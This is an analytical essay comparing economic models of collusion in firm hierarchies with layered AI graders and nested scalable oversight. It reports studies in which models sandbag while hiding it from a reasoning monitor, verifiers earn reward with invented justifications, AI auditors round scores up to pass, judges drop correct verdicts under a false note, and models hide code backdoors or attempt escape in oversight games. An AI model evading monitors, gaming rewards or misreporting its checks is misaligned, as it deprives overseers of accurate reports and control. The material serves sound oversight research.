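Tirole's hierarchy has only three tiers, so it cannot show whether the cost of collusion grows with firm size. In the simplest incentive-wage model, a reward for evidence can prevent some bribes at every layer. The owner gives the supervisor whatever wage a shirker forfeits. The shirker cannot offer her more than that to keep quiet, so she reports him. The same rule rewards a manager for reporting a lazy supervisor, and so on up the hierarchy. It costs the firm nothing, because the reward comes out of the shirker's wage and nobody shirks if everyone expects honest reports. In Tirole's model, by contrast, the owner has to pay for evidence even when everyone behaves well, because easy jobs turn up by chance.

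The rule fails if the worker and supervisor collude in advance. The worker can idle and let the supervisor catch him, and the two can then split the forfeited wage paid to her. Together they receive as much money as if he had worked, and he avoids the effort. The rule also fails if the supervisor can invent evidence, because she would accuse honest workers to collect their pay.

In Strulovici's model, an agent may commit a crime, and a monitor may investigate him or falsely accuse him. If the monitor makes an accusation, a second monitor checks whether it was justified, a third checks the second's claim, and so on. Each monitor can hide what he finds in exchange for a payment from the person below him in the chain.

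Two requirements make the rewards grow along the chain. To stop a monitor from selling his silence, his reward for exposing the monitor below must be at least as large as the punishment that monitor faces. To stop him from making false accusations, his own punishment, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, must be at least as large as his reward. Together, these mean that each reward must be at least the previous one divided by the chance that a false accuser gets punished. If that chance is 80%, rewards must grow by at least 25% per link, reaching about 87 times their initial size after twenty links.

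Strulovici proves that truthful investigation is impossible anywhere in the chain of monitors if rewards are capped and investigators sometimes miss what they are looking for. He concludes that institutions depend on some monitors behaving ethically. If monitors who make no accusation can be investigated too, his proof also requires that an investigation finds wrongdoing less than half of the time.

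The budget for Strulovici's monitors is capped, whereas a firm's revenue grows with each layer it adds. The threshold for rising pay therefore seems to apply again: false accusations and bribes limit the firm only if rewards must grow from layer to layer by a factor at least as large as the span. At a span of 5, this means that false accusers escape punishment at least four times in five. This is only a rough translation of Strulovici's result, because he does not consider firms, and a firm would also need managers with enough pay to lose.

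### Conflicting audit reports

A worker and supervisor who plan ahead can agree on what to tell the owner, so the owner needs information from someone outside the pair. Mookherjee mentions Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in which an external auditor cross-checks an internal auditor who may be colluding with the workers. In a large firm, the outsider can be a superior or a neighbouring supervisor, and Datta's and Tsumagari's models differ in which they use.

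According to Datta's abstract, the possibility of collusion strains the firm enough to keep its size finite. Mookherjee describes the supporting argument as a sketched example. In it, superiors evaluate supervisors by auditing production workers in the supervisors' divisions. The span of control is limited, so the firm can grow only by adding layers. The risk that audit reports from successive layers will contradict each other deters collusion, but this risk falls as the firm grows.

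Mookherjee doesn't explain why contradictions become rarer, but it's possibly because two audits can contradict each other only if they cover the same worker. Suppose that the span is 5 and that everyone from the second layer of supervisors up audits ten production workers, chosen at random from the whole unit below. A manager takes a bribe and reports that all ten workers she audited did well, when none did. Her superior discovers the lie only if one of his own ten audits covers one of the same workers.

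| Production workers under the superior | Chance that the two sets of audits overlap | Penalty needed to deter a bribe of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 625 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 3,125 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 15,625 | 0.6% | 157 |

The penalty soon grows nearly fivefold with each layer. If the firm can punish managers only by withholding pay, their pay must at least equal the penalty, so it has to rise almost as fast as the span. In the upper layers, each added layer costs about 0.05 per production worker, so the total per worker grows without bound. The firm therefore has a best size, as Datta argues.

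The limit may be high, though. If each production worker leaves a margin equal to one bribe, about twenty layers of such managers would use it up. With only one audit per manager, each layer would cost 5 per production worker, and the firm would struggle to support even one. Bribes are probably larger for higher-ranking managers, which would also lower the limit.

The superior can do much better by choosing whom to audit. If he picks two workers from each direct subordinate's list of ten, he is certain to discover a manager who lied about all ten, whether the unit has 125 workers or 15,625. The limit disappears because the chance of a contradiction no longer falls with size. For this to work, he must know whom his subordinates audited, and they must not be able to change the lists afterwards. A manager who lies about only one worker would still escape four times in five, whatever the firm's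 size.

Tsumagari's firm has this overlap because neighbouring supervisors watch the same workers. Mookherjee reports that collusion does not limit the size of this firm, since it grows horizontally and control losses do not cascade from layer to layer. Preventing collusion may still cost the owner something, because a worker who wants to hide his idleness can bribe both of his supervisors. But he has to bribe two people whether the firm has 100 workers or 100,000, so the cost per worker stays the same.

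Whether collusion limits firm size therefore depends on how the chance that someone independently rechecks the same work changes as the firm grows. In Datta's sketch, that chance falls with every layer. It stays constant in Tsumagari's model, and also in a tall firm whose superiors recheck their subordinates' audits. Having a single boss limits firm size only if superiors choose their audits without regard to what their subordinates have already checked. Tsumagari's model also has a weakness that Datta's lacks, because somebody must compare reports from more and more supervisors. If the owner does not have time to do this, she will need managers to do it, and the firm will start adding layers again.

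Collusion could also affect the firm's boundary rather than its number of layers. Burlando and Motta, in *Collusion and the Organisation of the Firm*, find that the best response to collusion is to let a worker choose between supervised employment and unsupervised independent contracting. An owner who can buy work from contractors has less need to prevent collusion at every layer.

Mookherjee concluded in 2009 that collusion is probably important for understanding why larger organisations tend to be less productive and why middle managers earn large rents, but that economists still had no tractable model of a determinate firm size based on collusion and supervision. He lists collusion, limited liability and managers' risk aversion as possible sources of control loss that models of larger hierarchies still need to include. The evidence on both sides of the disagreement about collusion is thin,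 because the result that collusion limits firm size comes from a sketch in a survey article and the result that it does not comes from an unpublished working paper.

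## Which of these assumptions hold for AI systems that evaluate other AI systems

Developers train a language model by scoring its answers and adjusting it toward the kinds of answer that score well. A program can score an answer when the solution is known, but a mathematical proof or medical advice needs a judge, often a second language model. The second model also makes mistakes, so some developers have added a third to judge it. These layers of evaluators resemble the layers of supervisors in a firm, with people in the owner's place at the top. But wages, which are central to most of the economic models, have no direct counterpart in AI systems.

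### A stack that grades proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a layered system that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for mathematical proofs. A generator writes the proofs. A verifier reads each one, lists its faults and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A meta-verifier then scores the verifier's analysis on whether the faults are real and justify the verifier's score. Mathematicians scored samples of the proofs and the analyses.

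| Model | Output | What sets its training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | A proof, and an analysis of its own proof | The verifier's scores for both |
| Verifier | A list of faults and a score | Closeness to the mathematicians' score, multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for the analysis |
| Meta-verifier | A list of problems in the analysis and a score | Closeness to the mathematicians' score for the analysis |

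DeepSeek added the meta-verifier because the verifier could otherwise earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Rahman's monitor poses the same problem, since she can give the right report without checking. With the meta-verifier, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so part of the rise may only reflect what it rewards. *CAPE* (2025), which multiplies the same three reward terms, reports that a meta-verifier cut invented faults from 19% to 4%.

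In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores. The verifier analysed each proof several times, the meta-verifier voted on the reported faults, and the proof received its lowest confirmed score. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a stack that relies more on people. Its meta-verifier compares the verifier's output with an expert's notes on the same proof and is instructed not to regrade the proof.

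The replication argument assumes that a superior can check a supervisor as easily as the supervisor checks a worker. That looked doubtful for firms, but Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Their argument covers only reported faults. In their labelling procedure, a proof in which the verifier finds nothing gets full marks without reaching the meta-verifier, so a verifier that wrongly finds nothing, like a supervisor who looks away, is not checked.

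### Checks that a model cannot foresee

Calvo and Wellisz's result depends on employees who cannot tell when a check is coming. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, October 2026), a theory of evaluation, makes it easy to state this condition for AI. A model has to treat two inputs alike if it cannot tell them apart, so it can work carefully on checked inputs and carelessly on the rest only if it perceives some difference between them. Monitoring is random for a model if it cannot tell the inputs that people check from the others.

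Mahran cites an experiment in which Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025) told models to underperform on purpose while another model read their reasoning. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models did not know about it, and 16–36% when they did. Knowing about the check therefore helped these models hide their underperformance, whereas the employees in Calvo and Wellisz's model respond to an announced check by working until it ends. In both cases, the owner learns less about ordinary behaviour from an announced check than from a surprise one.

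### Reward is not a wage

In this kind of training, a reward is a number that the algorithm uses to decide which answers to make more likely. Doubling every reward costs the trainer no more money, and the model has no outside option because it cannot resign. A firm pays the incentive wage, *c*/*p*, so that an employee who will probably get away with shirking has a lot to lose, but a trainer has no such wage to pay. Answers that nobody scored are also left out of training, whereas a firm still pays the full wage to employees whom nobody checked.

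Something like a rent could survive if a model puts resources into raising its score instead of into useful work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), an economic model of firms that use AI agents, treats this as a diversion of the firm's AI capacity. The owner loses output to diversion, much as she loses money to a rent. She can reduce diversion by buying verification, whose cost rises with the square of its intensity. Owners in the model do not necessarily buy too little verification, and whether more would be better for everyone depends partly on risks that the firms share.

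The nearest thing to a wage bill is the cost of running the graders. According to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the strongest judges write long critiques and sample them many times, which makes grading a large share of the cost of each training step. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading 1,000 answers to a set of medical questions cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

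Whether this bill limits the number of levels depends on how much each level checks. Suppose each grader costs β times as much per verdict as the one below and reviews one in every *s* of its verdicts. The total cost is then the same series as in the case of rising pay, and it stays finite if β is smaller than *s*. At the prices above, β is 296. If having Opus check a verdict costs the same as having it grade an answer, checking 1% of Gemma's verdicts would raise the bill from $0.45 to about $1.78 per 1,000 answers, and checking all of them would raise it to $133.65.

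If every level reviews every verdict of the one below, the computation needed grows without limit as the developer adds levels. It grows faster if each verdict gets several reviews, as in DeepSeek's automatic labelling, which ran 64 analyses of each candidate proof for the hardest problems. A tall hierarchy therefore needs little computation only when its upper levels check a small random sample. Calvo and Wellisz's firm stays profitable at any height in the same way.

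### Capped rewards and limited liability

Rewards usually have a cap. DeepSeek's verifier receives a reward between 0 and 1, and an answer in Plesner and colleagues' training can earn at most 1. Both teams used group relative policy optimisation, a training method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and the algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average. Plesner and colleagues also describe dividing that difference by the group's standard deviation.

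In an invented group of eight answers, seven score 1 and the eighth scores 0 because the grader caught a lapse. After standardising, the seven receive +0.38 each and the eighth receives −2.65. Lowering the 0 to −100 would not change the standardised scores, so the trainer, like a firm under limited liability, cannot make up for rare detection with a harsher penalty.

But the trainer does not have to pay a rent either. Suppose four of the eight answers contain a lapse, and the grader catches 1% of lapses. In 96% of such groups it catches none, so all eight answers score the same and the group provides no training signal. The trainer needs about 25 groups to get one informative group, so rare detection increases the computing time she needs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model built first for Indian languages, shows that the waste can be large even with reliable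 grading. Training discarded 35–49% of the groups that a pass-or-fail program graded, because their answers had all passed or all failed.

Capped rewards therefore block large fines, as limited liability does, but unlike limited liability they do not give managers a share of the profit. McAfee and McMillan's limit on firm size needs managers who keep a margin that the owner cannot recover, and a grader has no way to keep one. The cap also matters less for planted errors. It forces Rahman's owner to plant more of them, and each one reduces her output, but a trainer loses almost nothing by inserting answers with known faults. DeepSeek did something similar by training its verifier on sound and flawed proofs that mathematicians had already scored.

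### When careful grading costs the grader something

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which tests models on a teamwork problem that the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982, gives two conditions for hidden shirking. Effort must have a downside for whoever makes it, and others must be unable to observe it fully. A grader whose trainer scores only the verdict meets the second condition. It meets the first only if its training or instructions penalise reasoning.

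When training does not penalise effort, models do not necessarily do as little as possible. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that training on correctness alone gives a right answer the same reward whether it took 50 tokens (word fragments) or 2,000. An employee rewarded this way would choose to produce only 50. Models trained this way often produce thousands of tokens, and developers have responded by penalising length.

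Penalties can cut effort sharply. In the Indic model's training, a bonus based on length drove reasoning to zero. A target that penalised both long and short reasoning still shortened it by 60%, and lowered the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The developers settled on penalising only reasoning that exceeds a generous budget. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports a more favourable case, in which average accuracy held up. On one AIME problem, the original model re-checked its correct answer seven times, one trained version did so three times, and another not at all. These experiments tested models that solve problems, but graders trained with the same penalties would probably respond the same way.

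A prompt can also put a price on a grader's effort. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) instructs its grader to finish as early as the evidence allows, because "each extra turn costs real money". It also forbids the grader to give credit without citing at least one piece of verified evidence, which limits how much checking the grader can skip.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested how an AI reviewer responds to such a price. The reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings, under stated costs for checking and for missing an error. In Lijo's theory, checking is worthwhile only if the draft's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error, *c* the cost of missing it and *R* the cost of repairing it. With κ = 5, *c* = 600 and *R* = 10 minutes, the threshold is 0.85%. The AI reviewer roughly followed this rule, checking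 everything or nothing and switching near the threshold. When the prompt said the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer made seven fewer checks out of nine. It then passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. An independent researcher ran the experiment, which covers one model.

The result matters more for the upper levels of a stack, where errors are rarer. Suppose one draft in ten contains an error and each level catches 90% of the errors that reach it. The error rate is then 10% for the first grader, about 1% for the second and about 0.1% for the third. At the costs above, the third would do best not to check. Planting errors is the natural remedy, as it was for Rahman's monitor.

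Skipped checks explain only part of what goes wrong, though. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges tools to run code, query databases and inspect files, so they could check whether another AI had completed a task. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, falsely telling each judge that a domain expert had already found the opposite of its usual verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks.

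Some judges stopped investigating once they found evidence that agreed with the note, and some invented evidence for it. But in 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overruled it. These two judges were slightly more likely to defer to the note in longer investigations, while the two judges with downloadable weights were slightly less likely to. Longer investigations may be harder cases, so this is weak evidence about effort.

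*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a similar gap between findings and verdicts. An AI auditor reviewed 23 research packages with planted faults. In 22 of them it correctly flagged one type of fault as critical but did not lower the score as far as the rubric required, and in 17 it rounded the overall score up just enough to reach the acceptance line. Rewarding such a grader for looking harder would not help, because it had already found the faults. It would help to have a program compute the verdict from the grader's findings, as the paper recommends.

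Longer reasoning doesn't reliably make a check more accurate. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model checked solutions to math problems. Its accurate checks mostly ran to fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 to 8,000, often in loops. A modest length penalty could improve some graders. The economic models have no equivalent, because in them more effort never makes supervision worse.

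### How far a grader's lapses reach

In Qian's model, a lapse at any layer lowers the output of everyone below by the same proportion. Graders also affect output when their scores train the model below, but their lapses seem to have a much weaker effect. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as graders, selected 12 and used them to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Three expensive frontier models then scored the results. Always using Gemma 4 26B as the grader led to scores that averaged one point (out of 100) below those from the best grader they tried, and saved 98.8% of the grading cost.

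Gemma 4 26B reached only 0.76 on one test of agreement with the expensive graders, on a scale from 0 to 1. If its errors had passed through in full, as in Qian's formula, the loss should have been much larger than one point. Random grading errors probably partly cancel out over thousands of answers. But losses can still be large. An even cheaper selection rule lost 6.2 points in one setting, and a grader that scored 0.54 on agreement left the smallest trainee well below its untrained baseline. The expensive graders cost too much to use for training, so nobody knows how well a model trained on their scores would have done.

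*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that careful grading has a larger effect. A third, stronger judge rated models trained by judges that reason before scoring far higher than models trained by judges that don't. The two results may be compatible, because even the cheap graders in Plesner and colleagues' experiment reasoned a little. Both studies also measure success by other AI models' ratings, which is a problem if the models make the same mistakes.

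### Shared errors instead of bribes

In most of the economic models, collusion requires a bribe. The generator in DeepSeek's stack cannot bribe the verifier because it has no money and cannot transfer its reward. But collusion harms the owner because faults at the bottom are left out of the report to the top, and a supervisor who cannot see a fault does the same harm as one who hides it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models share errors. Their index is how often two models give the same answers, including the same wrong ones, minus the agreement expected from two independent models that are right as often as those two. Nine judge models then marked the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the correlation between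 similarity and marks averaged 0.84. After the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the marked models, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, another developer's model. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

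Judges could favour similar models without having a preference for familiar work. A judge that wrongly believes an answer to be correct will mark it as correct whoever wrote it, and a similar model is more likely to have written it. The study is correlational, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. In tentative evidence from newer models, Brown and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way to the false note less often than Claude Opus 4.7 on two sets of tasks in which Sonnet 4.6 had done the work being judged.

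Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. This is a bad sign for hierarchies with many layers of AI graders. If two graders each miss 10% of faulty answers and their misses are independent, 1% of faulty answers get past both. If they have the same blind spots, 10% get past both, and adding more graders of the same kind does not help.

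Developers sometimes build this overlap into the stack. DeepSeek trained its generator starting from the verifier, later combined both skills into the starting point for the next verifier, and also trained the verifier to do meta-verification. The three tiers are therefore largely one model. Plesner and colleagues also used Qwen3 8B as a grader, so one trainee was graded by a copy of its own starting point. Training with this grader gave results below the untrained baseline, although on one test it agreed with the expensive graders about as well as Gemma 4 26B did. They do not identify the cause, but shared errors would explain the poor results.

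Datta's collusion argument depends on independent second checks becoming rarer as a firm grows. When two AI graders share errors, the second check is less independent even if it covers the same work. Shared errors are also harder to remedy than bribes, because an owner can pay a supervisor to reveal what she saw, but a grader that missed an error has nothing to reveal. Mahran proves that an added monitor helps only if it can tell apart two inputs that none of the existing monitors can. By that criterion, a weaker grader that makes different mistakes can help more than another copy of the best one.

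Showing the upper grader the lower one's verdict adds another source of agreement. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a claim from an earlier AI judge influenced the next judge substantially, though less than the same claim from an expert. A meta-verifier has to read the verdict it grades, so it is probably always exposed to some of this influence.

### Who checks the top

Mahran describes any judge, human or AI, by the distinctions it can draw. Inputs that the judge cannot tell apart belong to the same cell, and the cells partition the set of all possible inputs. The judge's verdict depends only on which cell an input belongs to. One judge is at least as sharp as another if it draws every distinction that the other does.

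In Mahran's example, a judge reads only the final answer to a problem, a digit from 0 to 9. This sorts all solutions into ten cells, one for each digit, and each cell contains both valid and flawed reasoning. A model that can assess the reasoning can reply as if it could not, and the judge cannot detect this. But a model that cannot tell an 8 from a 3 cannot hide this, because it must give the same reply to both when the correct replies differ. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but not a maximum.

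The same applies when a supervised model tests its supervisor. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the model sends the supervisor an input and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from that input. A supervisor that passes on every input draws at least the distinctions that the model draws. The test cannot show whether the supervisor also draws distinctions that the model misses, which it must do to correct the model's blind spots.

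In Mahran's terms, a model can confirm that its supervisor is sharper only if the supervisor chooses to show it. Similarly, a colour-blind man can test whether a friend sees a difference between two balls that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or not, and asks her whether he did. If she is right twenty times in a row, she must see a difference, but she could also guess on purpose and reveal nothing. A third evaluator could settle the matter, but someone would have to certify that evaluator too, and Mahran concludes that the regress has "no privileged end point".

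The theory is limited in practice because its guarantee requires testing every input, which is impossible, and because real perception is a matter of degree. A system that only copies its input passes the echo test without understanding anything. But two judges can together draw finer distinctions than either could alone when each notices differences the other misses, which Mahran expects to be the usual case.

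The owner in the economic models needs no checking because she keeps the profit, so she loses her own money if she supervises badly. The models also assume that whatever she finds out about a subordinate's work is true, and that she is more likely to find out if she spends more time on each subordinate. In Mahran's theory, more time does not help a judge see a difference it cannot perceive. The people at the top of an AI stack may have the owner's motive to supervise well but be less able to find out what the AI models below them did, particularly when those models are better at the task.

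Their motive is also weaker than hers. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a company that verifies its AI systems pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, because its precedents and tools help everyone else. In the limiting case, companies stop verifying.

People can still put an upper limit on the error rate by checking a sample. Lijo calculates that 352 faultless drafts in a row would justify 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. This limit covers only faults that the checkers can recognise.

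*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that extra monitors do not solve this problem if they all read the same record. Readers who see only a paper's text cannot tell a real citation from a convincing fake, however many of them there are, because the text is the same in both cases. Searching the literature settles the question because it brings in outside information. Li and colleagues also argue that people must remain at the top because they have the authority to set and revise the system's goal. An owner has that authority too, regardless of how well she can observe the work. But it determines only what counts as a good answer, not whether a particular answer is good.

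### Why a stack may not be a firm

A firm adds supervisors because each one can watch only a few people, but a developer can run as many copies of one grader as it can pay for. Plesner and colleagues measured Gemma 4 26B at about half a second per answer on a single H100, a common AI chip, so 96,000 answers would take 14 hours. A stack of graders that handles a million answers needs no more levels than one that handles a thousand. An extra level is worth adding only if it improves the verdicts, so the question of whether profit rises with every layer arises only for the people at the top, whose time is as scarce as the owner's.

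The replication argument also assumes that employees behave well because they may be checked. A model's weights do not change after training, so it behaves as past checks have shaped it whether or not anyone will check it again, unless it can distinguish checked inputs from unchecked ones or its prompt describes the consequences of an error. The developer can therefore do most of its checking during training, while a firm has to keep checking for as long as it employs people.

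The incentive models are a reasonable guide to AI evaluators that are still being trained, because a model that finds an easier route to the same reward is hard to distinguish from a shirker. DeepSeek's verifier was in that position until a meta-verifier checked its reports. The incentive models are a poor guide to Brown and colleagues' judges, which reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it with nothing to gain.

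Williamson's older model, in which each layer loses information even when aims don't conflict, may fit those judges better. An auditor that finds a critical fault but still gives an acceptable score has lost information in this way, and no wage would recover it.

For AI systems, the equivalent of a manager who goes to the shop floor is a program that inspects the work directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares such programs with an AI judge on 120 attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks in ordinary software. The judge, which worked from the agent's actions and screenshots, matched the human verdict on 95 attempts, and the programs, which read the software's state, matched it on 113. People have to write such programs for each kind of task, but the result does not depend on another model's account of the work.

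## How many levels of AI evaluation help before accuracy falls

Many tasks have no program to check the result, so people who rely on AI judges must decide how many levels of them to use. Two limits could matter. A limit on depth is the number of levels beyond which adding another makes the verdicts worse. A limit on volume is the amount of work beyond which the people at the top can no longer oversee it properly. The volume limit is more like a limit on firm size, but most of the research concerns depth. It suggests that splitting a hard check into steps can help a great deal, though the best number of steps is finite for any given gap in ability.

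### Checking a stronger model in steps

A judge that is much weaker than the model it judges may miss most of what goes wrong. Nested scalable oversight is a proposal for closing this gap gradually. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which, if the check succeeds, becomes trusted and checks the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated the chance that such a chain succeeds. Every step has to succeed, because a model that evades its check goes on to oversee the others. The chance for the whole chain is therefore the product of the chances at each step, much as output in Qian's firm depends on the product of the layers' efforts.

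They estimated these chances from four games between an overseer and a model instructed to get past it.

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge that cannot see the source text picks the winner.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program and the overseer has to spot it. The program must still pass its original tests, and the fault must cause a wrong output on an input that the model chooses.
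- In Wargames, a fictional AI tries to escape from its developer over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI escaped.

Up to 14 models played each game against one another, and each received a rating in each role under the Elo system used in chess. Players with equal ratings each win half of their games, and a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent has a 91% chance of winning. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers.

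A model's game rating was expected to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then flatten again once extra ability no longer helps. Results from a counting game with a known best strategy roughly matched this shape. The table gives the results for the oversight games. Its last column is the estimated chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable than the first overseer, using the best number of oversight steps.

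| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Chance of success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks best partly because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. In Backdoor Code, the more capable models were more likely to produce a fault that worked but no better at hiding it, and even the strongest got past the weakest overseers only about half the time.

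### Why the best number of steps is finite

In the simplest version of the theory, each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the last model in the chain is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. With *n* equal steps, each opponent is 800/*n* points more capable than its overseer, which leaves the overseer a lead of 400 − 800/*n*. The chance that every step succeeds is

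1 / (1 + 10^(2/*n* − 1))ⁿ

| Steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 133 | 68% | 32% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 6 | 267 | 82% | 31% |
| 10 | 320 | 86% | 23% |
| 20 | 360 | 89% | 9% |

Four steps are best, and twenty are about as bad as one. Smaller steps help because they bring each opponent closer to its overseer's level. But even against an equal, the overseer leads by only 400 points and wins 91% of the time, so each step fails at least 9% of the time, however small it is. The sum of these failure rates grows without limit as steps are added, so by the finite-sum test from Qian's model, the overall chance of success goes to zero.

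The best number of steps depends mainly on how much advantage the overseer has over an equally skilled opponent. With no advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win each step, and a single step is best. For example, at a gap of 800 points, the chain succeeds 1.0% of the time with one step and 0.8% with two. With an advantage of 400 points, two steps beat one once the gap exceeds about 277 points.

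Nesting helps far more when the overseer's advantage is larger. With an advantage of 1,100 points and a gap of 1,600, one step succeeds 5% of the time and nine steps succeed 96% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that as the advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches the gap times ln 10 divided by 400, or one step for every 174 points of the gap.

These calculations hold the final model's ability fixed. The closest parallel to the economists' question about firm size is whether the chain can keep extending to ever more capable models. With a constant advantage of 400 points, the best step is always about 200 points. Each further 800 points therefore requires four more steps and cuts the chance of success to a third of what it was, from 33% to 11% and then to 4%.

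The outcome changes if overseers benefit more from general ability than their opponents do. If each point of general ability adds 1.5 points to an overseer's rating and 1 point to an opponent's, then with steps of 200 points the overseer's lead is 200 at the first step, 300 at the second and 400 at the third. The losses shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and the chance of success stays above about 52% however capable the final model is. Engels and colleagues found that overseers gained faster in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so the chance of success in those games could level off above zero. But that level could be very low, and the chance would have no lower limit above zero if the overseers' ratings flattened out before their opponents' did.

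Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. Opponents start behind but gain faster, so two steps are best at moderate gaps and one step is best at large gaps.

### How far the estimates carry over to newer models

The argument for a finite best number of levels should apply to models of any generation, because it requires only some minimum loss at each step. The estimated chances in the table are much less certain, because they come from extending fitted lines beyond the data. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were 400 points apart. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025.

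Newer models could change the slopes too. In Backdoor Code, the opponents' ratings rose mainly because better models more often produced a fault that worked. Models of late 2026 write much better code, so most of that gain has probably already happened. Whether oversight then gets easier or harder depends on whether these models also hide faults more cleverly, and the 2025 data show no trend in that.

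Engels and colleagues prompted their models to deceive but note that training them to do so would be more realistic. They tested only single steps, not a whole chain. Multiplying the chances of success at each step assumes that the steps are independent. If all the steps succeeded or failed together, a four-step chain with a 76% chance at each step would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%. Shared errors weaken a stack of graders that all check the same work, but they can raise the chance that every step in a chain succeeds. Other kinds of dependence could lower that chance, for example if later models learn from earlier evasions.

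In the theory, a model also counts as trustworthy once its overseer wins. Winning means spotting a hidden fault or preventing an escape, but the developer must still correct the model before relying on it as the next overseer. That correction can fail too, so the true loss per step is probably larger than the loss estimated from the games.

### Critiques of critiques

Another way to add levels is to have each one judge the criticism written by the level below. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether judging gets easier at higher levels. One person answers a multiple-choice question and explains why. A critic reads two such answers and gives a verdict on the question. A second-order critic reads two critiques and the answers behind them, and a third-order critic reads two second-order critiques and everything below.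 Every critic sees the original question and answers, so information doesn't have to be relayed from level to level as it does in Williamson's chain of command.

In the first experiment, people judged other people. The 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most worked full-time labelling data. Each task had 64 questions, and participants had up to 20 minutes per question at each stage. The cells give accuracy, confidence on a scale of 1 to 5, and time in minutes.

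| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-order critique | Third-order critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College English test | 49%; 3.1; 18.4 | 58%; 3.3; 17.0 | 61%; 3.5; 15.8 | 67%; 3.8; 14.2 |
| School mathematics | 66%; 3.2; 14.6 | 83%; 3.9; 14.6 | 91%; 4.0; 15.5 | 94%; 4.0; 14.1 |
| Chinese reading | 72%; 3.8; 17.8 | 79%; 4.0; 13.9 | 84%; 4.1; 10.3 | not tested |
| Visual puzzles | 65%; 3.9; 16.7 | 75%; 4.2; 16.0 | 80%; 4.3; 15.0 | not tested |
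| Civil service exam | 70%; 3.8; 16.3 | 84%; 4.0; 15.5 | 86%; 4.0; 12.6 | not tested |

Accuracy rises at every stage, but part of the gain comes from extra work. A second-order critique uses two answers and two critiques, so Wen and colleagues count it as five pieces of work and compare it with majority votes that take similar effort. It beats a vote among answers by an average of 4.5 points across the five tasks, but a vote among critiques by only 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. The third order does better, beating the best vote of similar effort by about 4 points in English and 3 in mathematics. With so few questions, differences of this size could easily be chance.

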